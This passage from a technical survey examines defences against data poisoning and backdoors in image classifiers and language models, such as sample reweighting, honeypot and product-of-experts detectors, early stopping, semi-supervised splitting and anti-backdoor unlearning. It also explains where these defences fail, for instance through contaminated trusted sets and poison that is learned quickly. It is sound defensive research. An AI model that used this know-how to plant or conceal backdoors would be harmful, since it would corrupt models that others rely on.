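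Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net learns a general rule for weighting samples instead of a separate weight for each one. A small network with one hidden layer takes a sample's loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The defender trains this network with the same comparison of gradients, so that it gives more weight to loss values at which samples' gradients tend to agree with those of the trusted set.

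The learned weight fell as the loss rose when labels were noisy, much as in self-paced learning, but rose with the loss when classes were unbalanced. On Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites with many labelling errors, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased, so the highest weights went to samples that were difficult but probably correct. On CIFAR-10 with 60% random label noise, where self-paced learning failed, accuracy was 84.1%. Without noise it was 94.5%, about one point below ordinary training. However, the weight depends only on the loss, so the method cannot separate a poisoned sample from a clean one with the same loss.

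Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed weights of this kind mathematically for two classes and very wide networks. They assume that gradients are similar within a class and opposed between classes. In this setting, the weights of correctly labelled samples first rise to 1 and those of mislabelled samples fall to 0, so a method with continuous weights in effect keeps some samples and removes the others. The weights stay at these values until the model fits the trusted samples almost perfectly.

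After that point, the trusted gradient is close to zero and no longer separates the two groups, so mislabelled samples may regain some weight. In an experiment with two handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled samples drifted slowly away from zero late in training. A defender could freeze the sample weights or stop training before the trusted loss levels off.

These experiments concern label noise and unbalanced classes, and the methods would probably do worse against backdoors. The trusted loss measures ordinary performance, which a backdoor barely affects. A clean-label poisoned sample even helps the model learn the ordinary task, so its gradient may point in a similar direction to the gradient of the trusted loss, which would give the sample a high weight.

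### What happens if the trusted set is contaminated

Random errors in the trusted set are often tolerable. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?*, prove this for labels that noise replaces with a uniformly random class at a rate η. They measure performance on the trusted set with mean absolute error, which has the useful property that its values for all possible labels of an image add up to a constant. The randomly replaced labels therefore contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and what remains is

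(1 − η) × the clean gradient

At 40% noise, the signal is 40% weaker but points in the same direction. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that corrects labels instead of reweighting samples. With enough data, a noisy set drawn from the training data can replace a clean one.

Poisoned samples do not cancel out in this way, because they all push towards the attacker's goal. Suppose that a share ρ of the trusted set is poisoned, that the clean trusted samples have an average gradient c, and that every poisoned sample has the gradient a. A poisoned training sample then gets a positive weight if

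(1 − ρ) c · a + ρ ‖a‖² > 0

If the clean gradient c and the poisoned gradient a both have length 1 and are slightly opposed, with c · a = −0.1, poisoned training samples receive some weight once more than about 9% of the trusted set is poisoned. If the poisoned gradients are three times as long, the threshold falls to about 3%. If the two gradients are perpendicular, which is plausible for a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged, a single poisoned sample in the trusted set gives all the poisoned training samples some weight.

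The problem affects many defences besides reweighting. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that most defences against poisoning need a clean base set, and that popular ones are sensitive to how clean it is. It proposes Meta-Sift, which selects such a set from the suspect data. The method relies on a model trained only on clean samples having a high loss on poisoned ones, and it can confidently select about 5% of a dataset as clean. Choosing a small clean set is easier than finding all the poison, so Meta-Sift may be useful for building the base set even though it removed few poisoned images in the tests of SAGE.

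### The honeypot defence

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, developed a reweighting scheme against backdoors in language models. Low loss is an unreliable sign of poisoning in these models, because a model that already knows a lot about language can learn a new task faster than it learns a backdoor. When the team adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to text, less than 20% of the samples it isolated were poisoned, and attack success remained above 67%.

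The early layers of such a model behave differently. They represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not enough to judge, for example, whether a film review is positive. The defence uses this difference:

1. The defender attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer of the language model.
2. They train the honeypot with the generalised cross-entropy loss at q = 0.5. This gives more weight to samples that it already classifies confidently, which at this layer are mostly poisoned.
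3. After one epoch of warm-up, they also start to train the main classifier, and compute for each sample the ratio W = honeypot loss / main classifier's loss, with the main loss averaged over the last 100 steps.
4. A poisoned sample has a low honeypot loss and therefore a low ratio. The main classifier trains only on samples with a ratio above a threshold c, which is 0.1 in the main experiments.
5. The defender discards the honeypot after training.

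The general formula for the weight is σ(W − c), where σ is any function that maps the difference to between 0 and 1. The main experiments used the hard version, which in effect chooses afresh at each step which samples to remove. A smooth sigmoid gave almost the same results, with attack success of 6.8% instead of 6.6%. This is surprising, because under the formula even a sample with a ratio of zero would keep a weight of 0.475. Either the implementation scaled the ratio, or a modest difference in weight was enough to limit the attack.

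The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on short film reviews of which 5% were poisoned.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 6.6% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 7.7% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 20.9% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
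| Sentence structure | 100% | 22.9% | 94.5% | 93.3% |

These were strong results in 2023. For the last three triggers, the best of the five older defences compared left attack success between 52% and 61%. Tang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to make poisoned samples harder to learn, and attack success stayed below 25%.

The threshold has to balance missed poison against lost clean samples:

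| Threshold c | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34.6% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 6.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 | 13.4% | 83.5% |
| 0.8 | 30.3% | 67.1% |

At a threshold of 0.05, some poisoned samples pass. At 0.8, the main classifier has lost so many clean samples that it often makes ordinary mistakes, which probably account for much of the measured attack success. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could see accuracy fall at high thresholds, but not attack success rise at low ones.

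### The denoised product of experts

The denoised product of experts also trains a shallow model alongside the main one, but it combines their predictions instead of comparing their losses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, build the shallow model from the first few layers of a language model. If b is its probability for a class and p is the main model's, the combined probability p̂ is proportional to

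p × b^β

where β controls the influence of the shallow model. Both models train to make the combined prediction match the label, and the defender then uses the main model alone.

The method has no explicit weights at this stage, but the combination changes how strongly each sample pushes the main model. With two classes, the push is proportional to 1 − p̂ for the given label, whereas in ordinary training it would be proportional to 1 − p. The implied weight is therefore

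(1 − p̂) / (1 − p)

Suppose that β = 1 and the main model gives a sample's label a probability of p = 0.5. If the shallow model has detected a trigger and gives the attacker's label a probability of 99%, the implied weight is 0.02. If the shallow model also gives the label 50%, the weight is 1, and if it gives the label only 10%, the weight rises to 1.8. The main model thus learns most from samples that the shallow model gets wrong, which include difficult clean samples but also mislabelled ones.

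Liu and colleagues add a "denoising" step to limit the effect of wrong labels, including those the attacker changed. They tested four versions. One explicitly lowers the weights of samples that the shallow model predicts with high confidence. The others make the model less sensitive to individual labels, for instance by training it on slightly softened labels. No version was consistently the best.

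The defender also has to choose settings such as β without any clean data. They use the two models to pick out two groups of samples. Samples on which the shallow model is confident and the main model is not are probably poisoned, and samples with the opposite pattern are probably clean. A good setting gives low accuracy on the first group and high accuracy on the second. This works only if the shallow model has found the trigger.

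The table gives attack success for BERT, a language model from 2018, on the same kind of film reviews.

| Trigger | No defence | Product of experts alone | With explicit reweighting | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97.8% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Added sentence | 99.8% | 18.2% | 15.2% | 21.9% |
| Sentence structure | 95.8% | 29.1% | 14.7% | 25.2% |
| All three mixed | 96.8% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 20.6% |

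The last column shows how often a model without a backdoor gives the attacker's label by mistake. With explicit reweighting, the attack's success rate against the defence is at or below this level for every trigger, so little of the backdoor seems to be left. The honeypot's 22.9% against the sentence-structure trigger may also be mostly ordinary mistakes, although that experiment used a different model.

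With explicit reweighting, clean accuracy was 89.3–91.6%, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on clean data. Denoising helped more clearly on a dataset of news articles, where the product of experts alone reduced accuracy from about 94.5% to 89.8–91.8%, and explicit reweighting raised it to 92.8–94.3%. With a different denoising method, the defence also worked on Llama-2-7B, where attack success was at most 19.5% on the film reviews and 8.9% on a dataset of offensive posts.

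Both studies used classification tasks, so their results do not show whether a shallow model would detect the poison in training data for open-ended answers, where the attacker may aim to instil a hidden preference rather than a fixed label.

### How an early wrong weight reinforces itself

In many of these schemes, the weights and the model depend on each other. In the honeypot defence, this feedback normally helps. The main classifier trains on clean samples, so its loss on them falls and their ratio W rises. Its loss on poisoned samples stays high because it doesn't train on them, so their ratio stays low.

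The same process can preserve a mistake. Suppose a clean review contains the word "wonderful", and the honeypot quickly learns to classify it, with a loss of 0.05. The main classifier is still near chance on it, with a loss of 0.7. The ratio is 0.07, below the threshold of 0.1, so the review gets no weight. If the main classifier had trained on the review and reduced its loss to 0.1, the ratio would have been 0.5 and the review would have stayed in. The review can still return if training on similar reviews lowers the main classifier's loss on it. Rare kinds of review have few similar ones, so an early mistake on them is more likely to be permanent.

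An early mistake in weighting poisoned samples gets worse because the samples are similar. If a few of them get full weight, the main classifier begins to learn the trigger. Its loss then decreases for every sample with that trigger, which raises their ratios and gives more of them full weight. The warm-up experiments by Tang and colleagues fit this explanation. On the film reviews, attack success was 100% with 200 steps of warm-up, the same as without a defence, and 8.6% with 400 steps.

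Self-paced learning has a similar weakness. A sample that starts with a high loss gets no weight, so the model does not learn it and its loss stays high. Raising λ lets the model train on more of these samples, but eventually admits mislabelled ones too. Sun and colleagues describe the same accumulation of errors in MentorNet, in which one network selects samples for another. To reduce it, Co-teaching trains two networks that select samples for each other, so that a network's mistakes do not feed directly back into its own training. This helps only if the two networks make different mistakes, and a strong trigger is likely to cause the same mistakes in both.

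Because of the feedback, soft reweighting can restore weight to clean samples, an advantage that the weighted counts do not capture. A clean sample with a weight of 0.2 still trains the model a little, so its loss can fall and its weight can recover. If its weight were zero, its loss could fall only through what the model learns from similar samples. But a poisoned sample with a weight of 0.2 can also recover by training the model.

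## Whether a reduced weight still matters after long training

Down-weighting a poisoned sample can become less effective as training continues, even if the sample's weight stays fixed at a low value. Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training sample, including wrongly labelled ones. After enough training, a sample with a weight of 0.01 can affect the final model almost as much as one with full weight.

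### Why a small weight only delays learning

Consider a linear classifier with two classes. A sample's margin m is positive if the classifier gives it its training label, and it grows as the classifier becomes more certain. With the exponential loss, a sample with weight w contributes

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m + ln(1/w)))

Reducing a sample's weight to w therefore has the same effect as adding ln(1/w) to its margin, as if the classifier already fit the sample better than it does. The shift is 1.6 for a weight of 0.2 and 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

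Once the classifier gets every training sample right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters, so all the margins grow without limit while the shift stays the same. A shift of 4.6 matters a lot when margins are around 5, but it is less than 1% of a margin of 500. Only a weight of zero, for which the shift is infinite, removes the sample. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, behaves the same way at large margins.

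The effect of the weight fades slowly, because margins grow only with the logarithm of the training time. Suppose two samples have perpendicular inputs of length 1, so training on one does not affect the other. If the margins start at zero and the step size is 1, a sample with weight w has a margin of about ln(1 + wt) after t steps.

| Training steps | Margin at weight 1 | Margin at weight 0.01 | Ratio |
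|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 67% |

The low-weight sample needs 100 times as many steps to reach any given margin, but it does eventually reach it. If k poisoned samples are identical, their gradients add up, so kw replaces w in the formula. In this simple case, the weighted poison count determines how fast the classifier learns the poison, but not whether it eventually does.

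After very long training, the classifier approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest samples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives an intuitive reason why weights cannot change this boundary. Giving a sample a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. The copies all lie at the same point, so the distances to the nearest samples stay the same.

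### Experiments with class weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

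The effect of the weights lasted well after the networks had fitted all the training data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the models with more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. A defender who trains for a few epochs may therefore stop while the weights still matter.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that higher weights can help a network learn rare classes earlier in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With higher weights for the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their mathematical model of this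 process, training ends in the same state with or without weights.

Byrd and Lipton also tested whether common training techniques preserve the effect of weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of it, probably because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not preserve the effect. For reasons the researchers could not explain, weights also kept some effect in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, but lost it without the normalisation.

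Removing some of the samples from one class had a lasting effect. The trained network assigned more test images to the other class, and adjusting the class weights did not correct this.

In another experiment, they flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the class weights still had little effect on the final network. The flipped samples had the same weight as the correctly labelled ones in their class, so this experiment did not test down-weighting suspicious samples.

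Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with three runs per setting and found that the effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again preserved part of the effect, and dropout did not. However, when one class had many more training images than the other, weights did not correct the imbalance even with L2 regularisation. Vo also trained a linear classifier on two crescents of points that no straight line can separate. The weights still affected this classifier after 10,000 epochs, because it had to misclassify some points and the weights determined which ones.

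### Which weights lose their effect

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier trained on separable data approaches the same final boundary for any sample weights between 1/M and M, where M is any finite number above 1. Its distance from that boundary after t training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, and the weights change only how large the distance is at a given step.

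Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, provided that each weight settles at a value above zero. The result also holds for the squared loss, where margins do not grow. If a linear model has more parameters than samples and fits every label exactly, training from a given starting point leads to the same solution whatever the weights. They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks.

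This theorem could apply to many adaptive schemes, but it does not cover samples whose weight settles at exactly zero, as can happen in self-paced learning and the hard version of the honeypot defence. The wide networks in the theorem also behave almost like linear models, but ordinary networks may not.

Zhai and colleagues show that L2 regularisation preserves the effect of sample weights only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse. For a defender, this worse fit will probably affect difficult clean samples as well as poisoned ones.

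Weights have a lasting effect if the model is too small to fit all the training data, but they may have to be more extreme than expected. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses this for networks in which only the last layer is retrained. With five samples per parameter and two classes, one of which makes up 20% of the data, the smaller class needs a weight of 7 to equalise the error rates, rather than 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With fewer than 2.5 samples per parameter, no weight can equalise them. By analogy, a weight low enough to suppress poison in a small model may be too high for a larger one.

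### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the exponential form of the usual losses. They propose a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, for example as 1/m. A sample with weight w then contributes

w / m = 1 / (m/w)

With w = 0.01, this is equivalent to multiplying the margin by 100. Unlike adding 4.6, multiplying by 100 does not become negligible as margins grow. In the example with two perpendicular samples, the low-weight sample's margin settles at w^(1/3) times the other sample's margin, or about 22% of it.

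They tested the loss on an unbalanced set of cats and dogs and on a small part of CelebA, using balanced test sets. "Stronger weights" are the ordinary weights raised to a power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA. The table gives test accuracy.

| Data and loss | No weights, long training | Ordinary weights, long training | Stronger weights, long training | Ordinary weights, stopped early |
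|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Cats and dogs, polynomial loss | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| CelebA, polynomial loss | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Weights improved accuracy after long training only with the polynomial loss. But stopping early with the ordinary loss worked about as well on cats and dogs and better on CelebA, so a defender who can stop early may not need the polynomial loss.

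Even with the polynomial loss, the theory predicts that the model will fit every training sample that has a positive weight. It would still give each poisoned sample the attacker's label, though with a smaller margin. The smaller margin might make a backdoor less reliable on new inputs, but the experiments included no poisoned samples.

### Stopping early and regularising on poisoned data

In all these experiments, the weights applied to whole classes or groups. A low weight on poisoned samples should also lose its effect over long training, but this is an inference from the mathematics, which applies to samples of any origin. Researchers have tested early stopping and regularisation on poisoned data, but mostly without weights.

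Early stopping works well if the model learns the poison more slowly than the ordinary task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), stopping after two epochs instead of ten reduced the success rate of an attack on a language model from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Training for all ten epochs with a tenth of the learning rate reduced the success rate to 29.9%, but lowered accuracy by 8.0%.

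To limit poisoning by stopping training early, the defender has to stop earlier than usual. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), attacks on a sentiment classifier succeeded even though training stopped when validation accuracy peaked. Accuracy had largely levelled off before then, while attack success was still rising. *TRAP* (2026) found something similar for language models that memorise private training text. Stopping at the epoch with the best validation result prevented much of the memorisation but not all of it. With further training, memorisation kept rising until about ten times that number of epochs.

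Models learn many image backdoors faster than the ordinary task. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues studied attacks that alter a whole dataset to make it useless for training. Stopping training at epoch 8 made one leading attack seven times less effective, but the poisons that models learned fastest did more damage even at the best stopping point.

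Reduced weights could make early stopping more useful against backdoors that a model learns quickly. In the simplified model above, a backdoor that takes two epochs to learn at full weight would take about 20 at a weight of 0.1, by which time the defender may have stopped training. This benefit follows from the theory, but the early-stopping experiments did not test the combination.

The evidence on L2 regularisation is mixed. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), test error rose sharply with the share of poison under a weak penalty but stayed almost stable under a strong one. The best strength depends on the attack, and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) chooses it using a trusted validation set. But in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), stronger regularisation generally increased test error, probably because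 the model fitted the clean samples less well.

Those attacks aimed to reduce general accuracy, and regularisation may be less effective against backdoors. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested spectral regularisation, which limits how strongly a network's layers can amplify their inputs. In a model trained on a mathematical task, it reduced memorisation of random noise from 34.6% to 0.2%, but memorisation of a backdoor stayed above 99%. Batch normalisation is not a safe remedy either, because *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that mislabelled samples had more influence on models that used it.

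### Setting the lowest weights to zero

A defender who wants to train for a long time with the usual loss can give the most suspicious samples a weight of exactly zero. Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from CelebA that this works. With ordinary weights and long training, accuracy on the worst group was 43.1%. When they instead discarded images from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, accuracy on the worst group was 72.1%, although this result varied considerably between runs.

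*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives suspicious samples negative weights so that the model unlearns them. A sample's weight becomes zero once the model no longer predicts the sample's label.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) combines soft weights with a hard cut for language models. In the main experiments, a user takes a model that normally refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on 5,000 samples, 10% of them harmful. The defender has 50 verified safe samples from the same task and a separate collection of 5,000 harmful ones. The defender adjusts the weights to move the weighted dataset closer to the safe samples (the "pull") and further from the harmful ones (the "push"), as measured in the model's internal representation.

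The defender then deletes the 20% of samples with the lowest weights and trains on the rest with a weighted loss. The stated reason for deleting them is that small gradients from harmful samples might accumulate and damage the model's safety. The table shows a language model judge's scores for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on general instructions.

| Treatment of the data | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
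|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| Random fifth deleted | 0.360 | 3.753 |
| Learned weights, no cut | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| Cut, then equal weights | 0.205 | 3.834 |
| Cut, then learned weights | 0.197 | 3.895 |

Deleting 1,000 samples accounts for almost all of the reduction in harmfulness, even though at least half of them were harmless. The weights alone did slightly worse than random deletion. However, the deletion depends on a good safe reference. Replacing the 50 reference samples from the task with general safe data raised harmfulness to 0.543, higher than with no defence.

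The result is weaker evidence against soft weights than it appears. The learned weights add up to 1 over 5,000 samples, so they average 0.0002, and the published formula for the final training applies the exponential function to them. A sample with ten times the average weight would then count only about 0.2% more than an average one. If the test without a cut used the same formula, it was almost identical to ordinary training. Training also lasted only two epochs, which is too short to show whether harmful gradients with small weights accumulate over a long run.

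## Splitting the data but still using the suspicious part

A defender who has divided a dataset into a clean part and a suspicious part can still use the suspicious part instead of deleting it. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes several defences that train on both parts in different ways. The defender can discard the suspicious samples' labels and keep their inputs, or train the model against those labels to undo a backdoor. Each choice changes how much harm false positives and false negatives do, so a filter that is too inaccurate for deletion may still be good enough for another use.

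### Dropping the labels

Without its false label, a poisoned photograph of a dog is just a photograph of a dog with a patch in the corner, and a model can still learn from it. Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled samples together by minimising

Σ ℓ(x, y) + λ Σ u(x)

where the first sum runs over the clean part and the second over the suspicious part, u is a loss that needs no label, and λ sets its influence. In MixMatch, the version that Gao and colleagues use by default, the model guesses a label for each unlabelled image and then trains towards that guess on altered and blended versions of the image.

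Their defence, adaptive splitting (ASD), recomputes the split in every epoch:

1. The defender starts with ten verified clean images per class and treats the rest of the dataset as unlabelled. Over 60 epochs, they gradually add the images with the lowest loss in each class to the clean part.
2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean part is the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Taking a fixed number from every class would bring in more poisoned images from the attacker's target class.
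3. For the last 30 epochs, the defender trains a temporary copy of the model on all the original labels for one epoch. The half of the dataset whose loss falls least becomes the clean part, and the defender discards the copy.

Low loss is a sign of a clean sample here, although in ordinary training it is often a sign of a backdoor. This model has trained on few of the attacker's labels, so it gives them a low probability. Difficult clean images also have a high loss, and the third step separates them from poisoned samples. One epoch is enough to learn a trigger but not a difficult image, so the loss falls much more on poisoned samples. Without this step, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

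In the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, ASD reduced average attack success over six attacks from 99.4% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.3%. It did so with a very crude filter that always flags half the dataset, so at least 47% of the clean samples are false positives when 5% of the data is poisoned.

The verified images are a weak point. With one verified image per class instead of ten, two of the four attacks tested succeeded about 99% of the time. Up to three poisoned images among the 100 verified ones did little harm, but with four, two attacks again almost always succeeded. When Gao and colleagues started from 100 ImageNet photographs instead of verified CIFAR-10 images, attack success stayed at or below 3.5%.

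### When the model restores the attacker's label

An unlabelled poisoned sample is harmless only if the model guesses its true class. If the model has already learned some of the backdoor, it may guess the attacker's label and then train on it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023), try to prevent this with two networks:

1. The "Victim" trains on the whole dataset for one epoch and afterwards only on suspicious samples, meaning those for which its own predictions have low entropy (it is confident). It becomes good at recognising the trigger and bad at the real task.
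2. The "Beneficiary", which the defender will keep, trains for 100 epochs on the remaining samples. The defender blends the most influential region of each image with the same region of another image, which tends to break up triggers.
3. For another 100 epochs, the suspicious samples return without their labels. The Beneficiary guesses a label for each, and the defender subtracts the Victim's predicted probabilities from it.

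Suppose the Beneficiary gives a poisoned image the attacker's label, and the Victim gives that label a probability of 0.95. Subtracting the Victim's probability leaves 0.05 of the label. If the Beneficiary labels a clean image "cat" and the Victim gives "cat" a probability of only 0.1, the subtraction leaves 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues added the components one at a time on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives attack success. The Blend attack overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, and the Dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image.

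| Training | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Suspicious samples deleted | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Deleted, with image blending | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% |
| Blending, suspicious samples returned with guessed labels | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% |
| The same, with the Victim's predictions subtracted | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

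Deletion alone failed against three of the four attacks because the filter missed too much poison. Against WaNet, returning the suspicious images to training reduced attack success from 25.2% to 1.2%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the Beneficiary gave poisoned images their true labels, which would teach it to ignore the trigger. The complete defence also subtracts the Victim's predictions from the labels of the trusted samples. This subtraction made most of the difference against the Dynamic attack, where the Beneficiary's guessed labels were less reliable. The complete defence kept attack success at about 1% or less on all seven attacks in the main comparison, with clean accuracy around 94%.

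Poisoned samples that the filter misses can corrupt the labels the model guesses for the suspicious samples. In the invented dataset, the filter catches 180 poisoned samples and misses 20. The missed samples teach the model the backdoor, so they influence q, the share of caught samples to which the model gives the attacker's label. In training, 20 + 180q samples then carry that label. This is 29 samples if q is 5%, 110 if it is 50%, and all 200 if it is 100%, as if the defender had never split the data.

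Dropping labels has no such benefit against clean-label poison. The poisoned image belongs to the attacker's target class, so predicting its label correctly links the trigger to that class again.

### Training against flagged samples

The defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL) in effect gives flagged samples a negative weight. It has four stages:

1. For 20 epochs, the defender trains on all the data but reverses the sign of a sample's loss whenever the loss is below 0.5, which is when the model gives the label a probability above 61%. This holds most clean samples near the threshold, while the model learns poisoned ones so fast that their loss still falls well below it.
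2. The defender flags the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. They train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy. The model still has the backdoor at this point.
4. For the last 20 epochs, they minimise the average loss on the unflagged samples minus the average loss on the flagged ones, with a very low learning rate.

The sign reversal in the first stage makes the flags much more precise. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

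The attacker had poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 images in that test, so the 500 correct flags were a poison recall of only 10%. ABL still reduced attack success from 100% to 3.0%. Attack success stayed at 100% when the researchers deleted the same 500 images and retrained the model, and when they replaced the images' labels with the predictions of a model trained on the rest. Training against a few poisoned images weakens the link between the trigger and the label, and the 4,500 missed images rely on the same link.

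Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and improved clean accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%. These were strong results in 2021, though the most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

False positives are more harmful here than under deletion, because ABL trains the model to misclassify samples whose labels are correct. The loss in the last stage also gives the two parts equal total weight. If 1% of the data is flagged, each flagged sample counts 99 times as much as an unflagged one. The filter flags 670 samples in the invented dataset, 490 of them clean, so each flagged sample would count about 14 times as much. If all gradients were the same size, the 490 false positives would cancel 73% of the influence of the 9,310 clean samples in the other part. High precision is therefore far more important for ABL than high recall.

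The harm also tends to grow as training continues. In ordinary training, a sample's push on the model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label, so the push fades as p approaches 1. When the model is trained against a label, the push follows the same formula but grows from 0.01 when p is 99% to 0.99 when p has fallen to 1%, so it does not fade once the backdoor is gone.

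On unpoisoned data, where every flag is a false positive, ABL reduced clean accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.9% to 88.3% on a subset of ImageNet. The losses were small, probably because ABL flags few samples and uses a low learning rate. Flagging a larger share removed backdoors more thoroughly but reduced accuracy.

### Stopping when the model no longer gives the attacker's label

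*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (PIPD) makes the flags more accurate and limits how long the defender trains against them:

1. The defender trains with ABL's sign reversal, then takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as a poisoned reference group and the 20% with the highest loss as a clean one.
2. In every layer of the network, they look for channels (parts of the internal representation) that respond much more strongly to the poisoned group. The measure is the highest value in the poisoned group minus the clean group's mean plus three standard deviations.
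3. They add up each sample's values in the selected channels and divide the dataset into two groups by this score.
4. They add the samples judged clean to the clean reference group and repeat the last two steps, for eight rounds in all.
5. They train normally on the clean part and against the flagged part, but only against those flagged samples whose given label the model still predicts.

The repetition matters because a larger clean group gives a better estimate of normal values. BadNets and Blend still succeeded about 99% of the time after one round, but after three rounds all four attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Recall also stayed above 99% and the false positive rate below 1% even from a poor start, when 80% of the supposedly poisoned reference group was clean.

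PIPD's last step prevents some of the damage that ABL can do. When the researchers applied both training rules to the same flags, clean accuracy fell sharply along with attack success under ABL's rule, but it stayed high under PIPD's rule. However, PIPD's rule treats a correct label the same way as the attacker's, so if a flagged sample is clean, the defender trains against it until the model gets it wrong.

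The researchers compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 in 2023. Separation errors are averaged over seven attacks, and the other two columns over nine.

| Method | Poison recall | Clean false positive rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| ABL | 90.6% | 1.07% | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| ASD | 94.7% | 47.7% | 1.7% | 93.0% |
| PIPD | 99.95% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 94.5% |

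ABL's recall is much higher here than in the BadNets example, which implies that the researchers flagged more than 1% of the data. ASD flagged about 45 times as many clean samples as ABL, but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The methods differ in other ways too, but this result is consistent with the idea that removing a clean sample's label does much less harm than training the model against that sample.

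PIPD assumes that the defender knows the dataset contains poison. Its third step always produces two groups, so on unpoisoned data it would probably flag clean samples and train against them.

### What each error costs

The table applies the different uses to the invented dataset.

| Use of flagged samples | 490 clean samples flagged | 180 poisoned samples flagged | 20 poisoned samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
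| Delete | Contribute nothing | Contribute nothing | Keep full weight |
| Weight of 0.3 | Keep 30% of their weight | Keep 30% of their weight | Keep full weight |
| Drop the label | Contribute their inputs, with guessed labels | Help if the model guesses the true class, harm if it guesses the attacker's | Keep full weight and can corrupt the guesses |
| Train against | Teach the model wrong answers | Weaken the backdoor | Keep full weight, but flagged samples with the same trigger counteract them |
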